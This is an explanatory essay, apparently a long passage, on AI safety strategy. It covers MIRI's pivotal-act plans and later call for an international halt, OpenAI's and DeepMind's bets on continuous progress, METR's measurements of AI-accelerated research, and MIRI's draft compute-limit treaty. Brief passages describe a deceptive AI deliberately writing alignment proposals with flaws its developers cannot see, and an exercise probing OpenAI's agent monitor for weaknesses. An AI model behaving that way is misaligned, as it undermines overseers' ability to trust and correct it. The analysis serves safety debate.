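Bensinger did not think that his answer weakened the challenge to Anthropic and DeepMind. He argued that an organization trying to build general AI needs a plan for aligning and deploying it, and that MIRI was not advancing AI capabilities. The argument depends on who creates the danger, since a developer whose plan fails may have built a system that harms everyone, whereas MIRI exposes nobody to an unaligned AI of its own if it builds none.

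In the comments on the challenge, Bensinger said that founding DeepMind and OpenAI had been a bad idea, but that starting such an organization could not always be wrong unless humanity should never build general AI. So a group that decides to build general AI is obliged to have a plan, and a good enough plan could meet that obligation.

One reader replied that MIRI did want to build a safe AI, so its plan for doing so was relevant. Yudkowsky had said in a video posted in 2011 that the institute existed to build a "Friendly AI", meaning a superintelligence with goals that are good for humanity. Somebody had to do it, he said, and "'Someone' is us". In 2013 the institute changed its mission statement so that it would build such a system only "as necessary". That year, one of its leaders said in Open Philanthropy's *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* that MIRI had to start making technical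 progress because no one else would.

People who were close to MIRI disagree about how serious the plan was. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) treats it as MIRI's central strategy around 2013. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that in about a decade of regular contact with MIRI's researchers he had mostly seen them try to make technical progress, build a research field and improve the thinking of people who would make important decisions. After rereading old discussions, he accepted that some people had seriously argued for just building the system.

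Whatever its plan in 2013, MIRI had no such project in December 2022, so Bensinger's defence holds for MIRI as it was when he wrote. The history matters more to the case against building. Wei Dai argues that the old plan was bad even if alignment had been easy. A small team could have missed hidden safety problems, it would have held enormous power if it succeeded, and most people would not have agreed to let it try. These objections apply equally to a company today, and they do not depend on sudden capability generalization. But MIRI's supporters had argued against them to defend its plan, so the objections never became widely accepted among people worried about AI. Wei Dai also blames the plan for inspiring others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

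Byrnes answered that MIRI had never presented its plan as a good one. As he understood it, the plan was very bad but every alternative was worse, so listing its faults could not refute it. A critic would have to name something better and compare the two. Byrnes also doubted that the plan had done much to start the race, and thought it more likely that Yudkowsky's talks and introductions had. A frontier developer such as OpenAI could also defend a very bad plan by saying it saw none better, and the dispute would then be about whether a better option exists.

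### The advice to aim for a pivotal act

Bensinger had also advised the people building AI, and that advice is open to criticism even if MIRI was not building it itself.

The pivotal act was part of a strategy that MIRI (2017) worked out backwards from the result it wanted. Humanity would need a long, stable period to decide what kind of future to create. Before that, somebody would have to end the danger that one careless group could cause a catastrophe by building general AI. MIRI thought this would take a new technology, and that the most likely way to get it in time was to have an AI do a few science and engineering tasks. A trustworthy project with a large lead over its rivals would build an aligned AI that could do those tasks and as little else as possible. Its developers would need to be able to explain what problem each part of the system was working on. MIRI did not believe that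 any existing project met all these conditions, and described its own research as a way to help a future developer meet them.

Yudkowsky repeated the requirement in *AGI Ruin* in June 2022, writing that he no longer cared which method anyone used, as long as there was good reason to believe that an AI capable of a pivotal act would not kill everyone. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, remembers colleagues discussing an AI that would melt all the world's GPUs, the chips AI runs on. When Taylor suggested using AI to earn billions of dollars instead, she was told the act had to be much bigger.

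Bensinger recommended choosing the sufficient act that would be easiest to align an AI to perform, which probably meant the one that required the least ability. Developers might, for example, design a system that normally looks for strategies within a single field. It would search across all fields only rarely and with its operators' permission, and they would check the results before it continued. This would leave developers less to get right and might keep the system's abilities from spreading further than the task required.

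But the advice concerns what to ask of an aligned AI, and developers would still need to know how to align it. Soares had made this point five months earlier, when somebody suggested to him that it might be fairly easy to teach an AI to limit its impact and defer to its operators, because those goals are simple to understand. He answered that some goals are easier to aim at than others, but that this leaves open how to aim a system and how to find out where it is aimed once its abilities have generalized. By that standard, Bensinger's advice does not address the problem either. The tu quoque reply is correct about the advice, even though MIRI was not going to carry out that advice.

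Another commenter objected that thinking humanity needs a pivotal act is very different from recommending one to the groups at the frontier. Such an act would take extremely good judgement, and the commenter thought these groups had shown bad judgement by doing capabilities research at all. MIRI's 2017 strategy had also required a trustworthy project, so it is unclear which company the advice was for.

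### From pivotal acts to a halt

In 2022 MIRI could not easily offer a halt as the alternative, because Soares had rejected the idea. In his review of research plans, he imagined a colleague who proposed getting AI teams to agree not to race, and replied that this had stopped being possible in late 2015. When the colleague suggested global coordination or national regulation instead, Soares said it "can't be done", though he encouraged people to prove him wrong. He suggested they practise on pandemics, since Covid had just given governments every reason to cooperate.

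He also thought coordination would not relieve enough of the pressure, because officials could not tell real solutions from bad ones and building an unaligned AI was getting cheaper each year. He conceded that good enough global coordination would count as a victory, but said the world was nowhere near it and "we're still going to need technical solutions".

Eighteen months later, MIRI had reordered its priorities. Its first was now an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, its second was public communication in support of that aim, and its third was research (MIRI, 2024). If governments were not ready for a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or stop the whole field later.

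Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, gave two reasons for the change. The first was that MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. In a late 2023 poll, most of its researchers expected general AI within ten years. The second was that the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his article was the most-read page on the magazine's site for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI catastrophe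 was. Bourgon, who was there, wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this at the start of the year.

The order of events supports this account. MIRI's main research programme had failed by the end of 2020, but Soares still rejected coordination in July 2022. If MIRI had turned to politics only because it had run out of research ideas, the change would probably have come sooner. It came after the public reaction to ChatGPT and to Yudkowsky's article. That reaction was real evidence against Soares's claim that coordination could not be done, though far from proof that it could.

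This evidence does not answer his other objection, that coordination would not relieve enough pressure. Bourgon addresses part of it in a footnote to his update, where he accepts that regulators may find it hard to tell when it is safe to resume. He mentions Soares's proposal that researchers instead work on making people more intelligent or on copying human minds into computers. Officials could judge much more easily whether such projects had succeeded, and the risks would be far lower. Another footnote says that Soares and Yudkowsky think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability, and should leave the problem to enhanced humans. The falling cost of building dangerous AI remains a problem, and a halt would have to adjust its limits and enforcement to keep up.

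Soares and Yudkowsky's idea of how alignment might eventually get solved therefore depends on a second technology that does not yet exist. In the comments, one reader argued that enhancing intelligence by selecting embryos would take decades or generations. Another answered that known genetic variants could already raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points. Even then, the children would have to grow up before they could help. Byrnes, replying to Wei Dai in 2025, doubted that extra geniuses would help by themselves, since existing ones have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI. Unless AI development halted, he expected more geniuses to bring the same outcome sooner.

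Some people thought MIRI was giving up on research too early. Lisa Thiergart, who managed its research programme, recorded her dissent in the update. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term, and she expected more from influencing decision-makers at the AI companies than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. She later helped start the new governance research team. Stewart reported in MIRI's newsletter that the team was to grow to between five and eight people by the end of 2024.

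A commenter argued that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure showed little. Physicists had spent decades searching for the ether before Einstein discarded the idea behind it. Soares had also called for more researchers in 2022. In 2024, MIRI said there was no longer enough time for them to succeed unless governments provided more.

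Wei Dai warned that this made the case for a halt depend too much on alignment being very hard. He said that if the next few years brought progress that looked real, MIRI would lose credibility, and other advocates of a pause might too. He put the chance of doom from failed alignment at about 50% and thought that was more than enough to justify a pause. A MIRI staff member replied that the organization also used other arguments, but admitted to being much less keen on government intervention if alignment could be solved in time.

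In its new strategy, MIRI concedes the tu quoque reply's point about its technical work. It had no method that would keep an AI aligned through a sudden jump in capabilities, and it no longer expected anyone to find one soon. MIRI answers the reply by offering a course of action that doesn't require such a method. In 2017 and 2022, its proposed way out of danger did require an aligned AI. Taylor recalls in *What about the “Task AGI” and “pivotal act” stuff?* that MIRI believed at the time that a pivotal act needed general AI. Habryka pointed out in the same exchange that an international ban could also count as a pivotal act. On that reading, MIRI kept its aim but now sought to achieve it through an agreement between governments instead of an aligned AI.

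The reply was therefore stronger in December 2022 than it became later. If a developer had accepted all of MIRI's criticism that month and asked what to do instead, MIRI's advice would have depended on solving the same problem. By January 2024, the developer could support a halt. MIRI wrote that such policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to do so.

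## OpenAI's 2025 safety page and the burden of proof

In 2025 OpenAI published *How we think about safety and alignment*, a web page where it restates its hope that AI will help align more capable AI and explains why it expects to find and correct its mistakes as it goes.

OpenAI used to expect general AI to arrive at a single moment, when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first general AI as one point in a series of ever more useful systems. If a jump is coming, a developer can only practise for it, by treating today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to call for. OpenAI did this with the language model GPT-2, which it withheld at first for fear of malicious use. If progress is continuous, a developer can learn how to make the next system safe from how people use the current one, so on this view releasing a model helps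 safety. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment.

OpenAI does not assume that today's training makes AI aligned by default, and it calls lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones. It uses several layers of safeguards, so that an accident would require all of them to fail. For superintelligence, it looks for methods that improve as AI does. For example, AI-written critiques have helped people notice flaws, and OpenAI used the reasoning of its o1 model to improve that model's alignment. OpenAI believes that "increased intelligence can be harnessed to align superintelligence", but concedes that this is "not yet proven" and that evidence from more capable systems could change its approach.

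In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's safety page was strong given its assumptions, but he strongly disputed several of them.

### DeepMind's case for continuity

Google DeepMind argued for the continuity assumption in much more detail. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that "there will not be large discontinuous jumps in general AI capabilities" while the inputs to AI (computing power, data and research effort) grow gradually. It makes no assumption about how quickly capabilities will grow from month to month.

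The assumption lets Shah and colleagues test their methods on each generation of systems and prepare only for abilities that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale. Their plan covers AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves goal drift and the new risks of superintelligence to later work. They think they would very likely have missed some major problem if developers went in one step from chatbots to an AI that made all human economic activity obsolete. They therefore accept much of the charge that their plan would fail in such a jump, and rely on the jump being unlikely.

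Smaller surprises are tolerable if no model goes in one step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably, and if the surprises are rare enough to handle with reasonable effort. They should also affect a narrow skill rather than everything at once, because a system that suddenly excels at one thing will usually still lack other skills it needs to carry out a dangerous plan.

Shah and colleagues begin their case with the history of technology. When thousands of people work on many parts of a problem, a breakthrough in one part rarely improves the whole very much, and a search for past cases found few large jumps. AI's record also looks fairly smooth on broad tests. One study predicted average performance on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. Another study extrapolated across a tenfold increase and had errors of up to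 20 points.

On single tasks, they found only a few jumps from chance to above 90%. One came with GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and another with GPT-4 on a test designed to trip up language models, each after roughly a tenfold increase in training compute. Finally, they considered specific ways a jump might happen, such as reasoning becoming coherent enough to unlock many abilities together, and judged them unlikely.

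They also point out weaknesses in this evidence. Some apparent jumps disappear under a smoother scoring method, but researchers may not know which method to use until after the jump. A new way of prompting or equipping a model could also raise its abilities after release, and people outside the company might discover it first. The evidence supports a low chance of a sudden leap in general ability. It has little bearing on the other half of Soares's claim, that trained good behaviour will not carry over, because nearly all of it measures what models can do.

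### Continuous progress can be fast

*A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”* belongs to a MIRI series whose authors speak for themselves, not for the institute. The writer first asks what OpenAI means by continuous progress. Forecasters use the word for progress that follows the trend in past data. But OpenAI also expects AI to start transforming the world within a few years, eventually changing it more than it has changed since the 1500s. The writer finds this prediction reasonable but thinks it depends on new processes such as recursive self-improvement. If OpenAI instead means that change will be slow and gradual, it contradicts its own forecast. The writer adds that being able to predict an upheaval does not make it safe.

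DeepMind's paper avoids the contradiction by measuring continuity against inputs. It also includes a simple economic model of how progress could be continuous and still extremely fast. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the research effort that goes into improving it:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI takes over all the research and runs on a fixed stock of chips, c. Research effort then grows with the efficiency of the software, so I = cA, and the equation becomes:

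dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β + 1)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next by more than the growing difficulty slows it down. Growth becomes faster than exponential, and in the model A reaches infinity at a finite date, though the curve has no break before then. In computer chess, where the data are best, economists estimated the ratio of λ to β at 0.83, which is too low for such growth. Their median estimates in other fields were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model omits the computing power that experiments need, which makes its predicted growth too fast, and it also omits the growing supply of chips.

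METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, has since measured a speed-up at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

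The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders must therefore take part of METR's conclusion on trust.

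A jump would put one model far above the trend, after which progress could return to its old pace. Acceleration makes the trend steeper, so developers still get intermediate systems to study, but those systems arrive sooner or differ more from one another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single step up with the Mythos model, but the internal models show a continuing acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and thought the data fitted a substantial jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

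It is also unclear whether the faster pace will lead to further acceleration. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and then stayed at that pace. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 might be the same one-time gain arriving later. METR's view that AI now drives most of the speed-up counts against this, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for that view.

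In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimated how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Capability comes from training compute as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. The easiest ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

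On these figures, a very large rise in research effort has produced a moderate rise in the pace of progress. That fits DeepMind's assumption, which counts work done by AI as research effort. It also supports the MIRI writer's point that continuous progress need not be slow. In the six months a company might spend studying a model before trusting the next one, Anthropic's models now improve about as much as they once did in a year. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

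DeepMind would respond to such speed by having AI do safety research too. Shah and colleagues expect AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the thinking that safety requires. This plan depends more on the hope that OpenAI calls unproven as continuous progress gets faster.

### Learning by building

OpenAI lists "embracing uncertainty" among its principles, and concludes that it should learn from deploying its systems rather than from theory alone. The MIRI writer concludes instead that if there is a decent chance superintelligence would cause human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to build it without doing so. Nobody is obliged to run an experiment that is likely to kill everyone just because its result would be informative. Scientists can also learn from observations they already have, such as the extinction of many large animals around the time humans reached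 their regions, which suggests what more intelligent minds can do to less intelligent ones.

The writer compares OpenAI's use of uncertainty with a 1954 tobacco advertisement that questioned the statistics on lung cancer, and with a 1997 Mobil advertisement that said scientists would know more about global warming within a decade. The comparison is harsh, since OpenAI openly lists misaligned AI among the dangers of its work. But in all three cases, a company treats an unanswered question about harm as a reason to continue.

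The writer also thinks that OpenAI left out difficulties it had acknowledged before. In 2023 it announced that its existing alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence, because people could not reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves. Yet its 2025 example of a method that scales, AI-written critiques, came from research published a year before that announcement.

The developers can answer that waiting would not produce the evidence they need. MIRI spent years on mostly theoretical work and found no method that would still work after a sudden jump in capability, whereas work on capable systems has exposed problems that a company can fix. METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found some, and OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the working system,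 according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI's *Research and releases* records that the company has also published a framework for investigating misaligned behaviour, with six initial reports. Shah and colleagues write that a model's users often discover abilities its developer missed.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how AI is speeding up the company's work, describes AI progress in a way that supports this approach. It says that ideas big enough to change the whole field come years apart, and that in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If alignment problems also show up as things that break, developers can solve many of them the same way, and their plans should change as they learn. OpenAI has already abandoned its earlier view of how general AI would arrive. It says it may limit future models to trusted users, or keep a model private and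 release only the tools it develops.

This is a good reason to study capable systems, but it does not show how capable the next one can safely be. Revising a plan also depends on recognizing the evidence in time. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven progress at twice the earlier pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it might be about to meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra thought it already had. On November 10 the company said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

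Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. On its 2025 page, OpenAI refers to a separate policy for hard trade-offs but names no finding that would lead it to give up its approach. A reader had made a similar complaint about the company's 2022 plan.

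### Having AI solve alignment

The MIRI writer says OpenAI's most central assumption is that it can build an AI able to solve the alignment problem. At some level of ability, an AI could do this work, and at some level it could cause a global catastrophe. Nobody knows where either level is or which comes first. If the dangerous level comes first, a developer would build an AI that could cause a catastrophe before having one that could solve alignment.

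In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could recognize a correct solution, because doing so would require a much deeper understanding of intelligence, and scientists have made little progress toward one in seventy years. If developers rejected each proposal in which they saw a flaw and asked for another, they would select for proposals whose flaws they could not see, and a deceptive AI would write those on purpose. Even if the developers noticed that it was proposing flawed plans, they might still not know how to make it stop. They might only train it to give fewer signs of its intentions.

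Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the field can tell good plans from bad ones, even when people write all the proposals, nobody is trying to deceive anyone and there are years to think. The replies to Soares's 2022 review partly support this doubt, since experienced researchers could not agree on which plans addressed the central problem.

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents did alignment research that people could check. The agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance by itself and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, though the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

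The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The researchers could recognize success because they had the correct answers. They would not have those answers for a superintelligence whose work no person can check.

AI can also help with the checking. Anthropic found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that good engineers had missed and that had caused past failures of its chatbot's website. OpenAI suggests that future AI might make formal verification practical, so that people could prove mathematically that a system meets a specification. People would not have to follow every step of the proof, but they would still have to judge whether the specification captured what they meant by "aligned", and alignment researchers disagree about questions of this kind.

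The objection is therefore stronger against asking an AI for a complete solution and trusting the answer than against using AI for many small pieces of research that people can test. Developers hope that enough of these pieces will add up to a way of overseeing systems beyond human ability, but so far they have shown this only in limited experiments.

### Who has to show that building is safe

The MIRI writer concludes that OpenAI has reversed the burden of proof. If a company says it is creating something far more intelligent than humanity, does not know how to control it and thinks it could cause extinction, the company has to show that it will not, rather than critics having to prove that it will. The writer asks OpenAI to speak plainly to the public and policymakers about extinction, to explain where it disagrees with those who think alignment is extremely hard, and to stop racing toward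 superintelligence.

Taken literally, the demand is too strict, since no evidence can bring a risk to zero. Shah and colleagues offer a more workable standard, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. A developer could state how much risk it accepts and show that its system stays below that level. If a jump would almost certainly cause failure, a developer that wants to keep the risk from jumps below 1% must show that the chance of a jump is below about 1%. Shah and colleagues call their evidence for continuity "relatively robust". It may be enough to guide research, but it doesn't support a figure that low.

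They also place a burden on the other side. Because general AI could bring enormous benefits, including better medicine and schooling, they write that decisions to forgo those benefits "require significant evidence and careful consideration". The benefits do affect how much risk people should accept, since some people may die during a delay from diseases that AI could have cured. But large benefits don't make a plan more likely to work, and people cannot weigh them against the danger unless the developer shows how large the danger is. People can also end a delay that proves unnecessary, but they cannot undo extinction.

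If builders carry the burden of proof, they can't meet it by replying that MIRI has no solution either. A doctor may find a fault in a drug trial without having a treatment of her own to offer, and her lack of one does not make the drug safer. If neither OpenAI nor MIRI knows how to keep a superintelligence aligned through a sudden jump in capability, then probably nobody does, which is a reason against building one. The reply would help OpenAI only if some system had to be built and the remaining question was whose method to use. A developer may argue that its rivals would build it worse, but that would not show that its own plan works.

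MIRI's lack of an alignment plan matters less for this reason, but MIRI still has to defend its call for a halt. Governments would have to restrict research and the use of computer chips, perhaps for decades, and MIRI needs to show that they could enforce those restrictions without doing unacceptable harm.

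## MIRI's draft agreement for an international halt

MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted an agreement for a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft has fifteen articles for a coalition that the United States and China would lead, with reasons and historical precedents for each article. In July 2026, Scher and colleagues published the main paper, without the draft articles, in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They call their numbers best guesses that negotiators should revise.

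Members would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce such a system, members would also stop work that brings it materially closer. People could keep using existing AI systems. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify a halt, since the nuclear industry already takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

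### Members and decisions

One country could achieve little by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The two countries would form an Executive Council, which other powers could join later. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and propose changes to the limits. Its director could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions.

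*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gave more power to an international agency. Its fifteen-member council could order an inspection of a suspected site by majority vote. In the later draft the council must agree unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. If the council agrees, the host country must admit the inspectors within 24 hours, but it doesn't have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

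The later draft relies more on the American and Chinese intelligence services, which would receive everything the technical body learns. That may suit two governments that would never leave their security to an agency. But if one vetoed an inspection, the other would have to decide what to do based on its own intelligence.

Other countries would have a reason to join, because only members could own or run large numbers of AI chips. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the arrangement to wartime alliances between enemies, such as China's Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a civil war to fight Japan. MIRI considers this a better comparison than nuclear nonproliferation, which aims to keep weapons from spreading to new countries, because a halt would stop the superpowers too. The wartime comparison depends on leaders seeing superintelligence as a threat on the scale of an invading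 army. MIRI accepts that the danger is not yet that clear to them and expects it to become clearer.

### Limits on training

The agreement measures the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. It measures groups of chips against the H100, an AI chip from Nvidia.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
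| Training a model with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Ban, apart from specific exemptions |
| Training an existing model further with more than 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Keeping chips with more capacity than 16 H100s together | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

The draft agreement sets its limits in FLOP, although ideally they would apply to what a system can do. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that developers can measure a model's abilities only after training it, which may be too late. They can calculate the FLOP in advance, and inspectors can check the figure by monitoring the chips. But FLOP is only a rough guide to ability, because better data or a better algorithm can make a smaller model more capable than a larger one.

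A training run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. The limit is below the compute used to train two capable open models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). The largest runs of that year used around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the limit. Existing laws set much higher thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and California's definition of a frontier model starts at 10^26.

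MIRI does not think the frontier models of 2025 were dangerous in the relevant sense. It set the training limit below the level of those models because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous one. It argues that the situation is like driving in fog with a cliff somewhere ahead, and that the driver should brake.

To train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would submit its code and a FLOP estimate, and give the technical body supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could examine the model during training and order a pause if its abilities or behaviour looked worrying. It could also exempt work it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP.

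The draft agreement sets a separate limit for existing models because governments cannot recall those already published. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published many of them for anyone to download. Governments might still be able to stop people from changing these models substantially through further training.

### Chips in declared data centres

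Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are roughly what a well-funded university lab has, so the chip limit would affect few individuals. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on a job together, or are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second. This rule is meant to stop people from splitting a large cluster into small ones on paper. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* acknowledges that sixteen is twice the number Yudkowsky and Soares called clearly safe in their book, but considers it likely to remain safe for some time.

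Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each member would have to find every larger cluster on its territory, bring it into a declared facility and send the technical body a list of the chips. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could usually stay where they are. Members would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. They would treat a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

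Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, because such sites use a lot of land and power. To find smaller ones, the authorities would rely on sales records, interviews, whistleblowers and sting operations. Under a timetable in an appendix, they would register all clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100. The timetable allows two years for the rest, which conflicts with the draft's 120-day deadline. MIRI concedes that governments probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as sixteen chips. Smugglers may also have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

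Governments could track new chips more easily, since few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce these processors. The coalition would track each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory where it could not do this would have to stop production. Taiwan's disputed status makes it hard for the island to sign. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its arrangement under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it accepts the treaty's principles and lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities.

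Besides finding the chips, inspectors would need to know what they are being used for. Running a finished model (inference) would stay legal. With current methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could require slow cables at sites that only run models. They could also measure power use, install tamper-proof cameras and repeat some of the operator's declared jobs to see whether the results match. If they could not verify what a facility was doing, the operator would have to switch its chips off. Chips that securely report their own use might take two to five years to develop, so at first inspectors would have to be on site continuously.

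### How long sixteen chips would take

The limit on unmonitored chips and the limits on training are meant to work together. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second in a low-precision format that developers use for training. In practice, a good training run might use half of that capacity. Sixteen chips would therefore perform

16 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

The time for a run is its total FLOP divided by this speed. Sixteen chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where reporting begins, and about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins. Matching the largest runs of 2025, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take them about 990 years. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours, which is why the timetable starts with the largest sites.

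These times assume that algorithms stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If T is the time that sixteen chips need today, then after n years of such progress they need only

T / 3^n.

A model that takes two years to train on sixteen chips today would take eight months after one year of progress and about 27 days after three. After a little over four years, a developer could train it with 10^22 FLOP without having to tell anyone. Matching the largest models of 2025 would take 990 years today, but about four years after five years of progress and 16 months after six.

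The coalition could respond by lowering the chip limit. To keep unmonitored clusters from becoming more useful for training, it would have to divide the limit by three every year, from sixteen H100s now to a fifth of an H100 after four years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so the limit would then cover some home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

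Progress can also come in large steps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the FLOP needed by a factor of about 7.2 in one step. Another step of that size would cut the two years to a little over three months, perhaps with no warning. MIRI adds that more recent data suggest the yearly improvement is much greater than threefold.

### Restricting research

For this reason the agreement restricts research as well as training. The restrictions cover research on better methods for training general AI, ways to train a model across many small sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. Research on applications such as medical diagnosis could continue if it did not make AI more capable in general. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that a limit on computing power cannot hold for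 long without it.

A division of the technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Members could not fund, publish or teach banned research. The technical body would keep a whitelist of approved techniques, and developers could use only those in runs above 10^22 FLOP. If someone secretly invented a better algorithm and used it in a large declared run, inspectors would see it in the code.

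Relatively few people can do this research. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. The coalition could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in organizations that do similar work. It could also pay them to do something else, as an international centre did in the 1990s when it kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would not help other countries build weapons.

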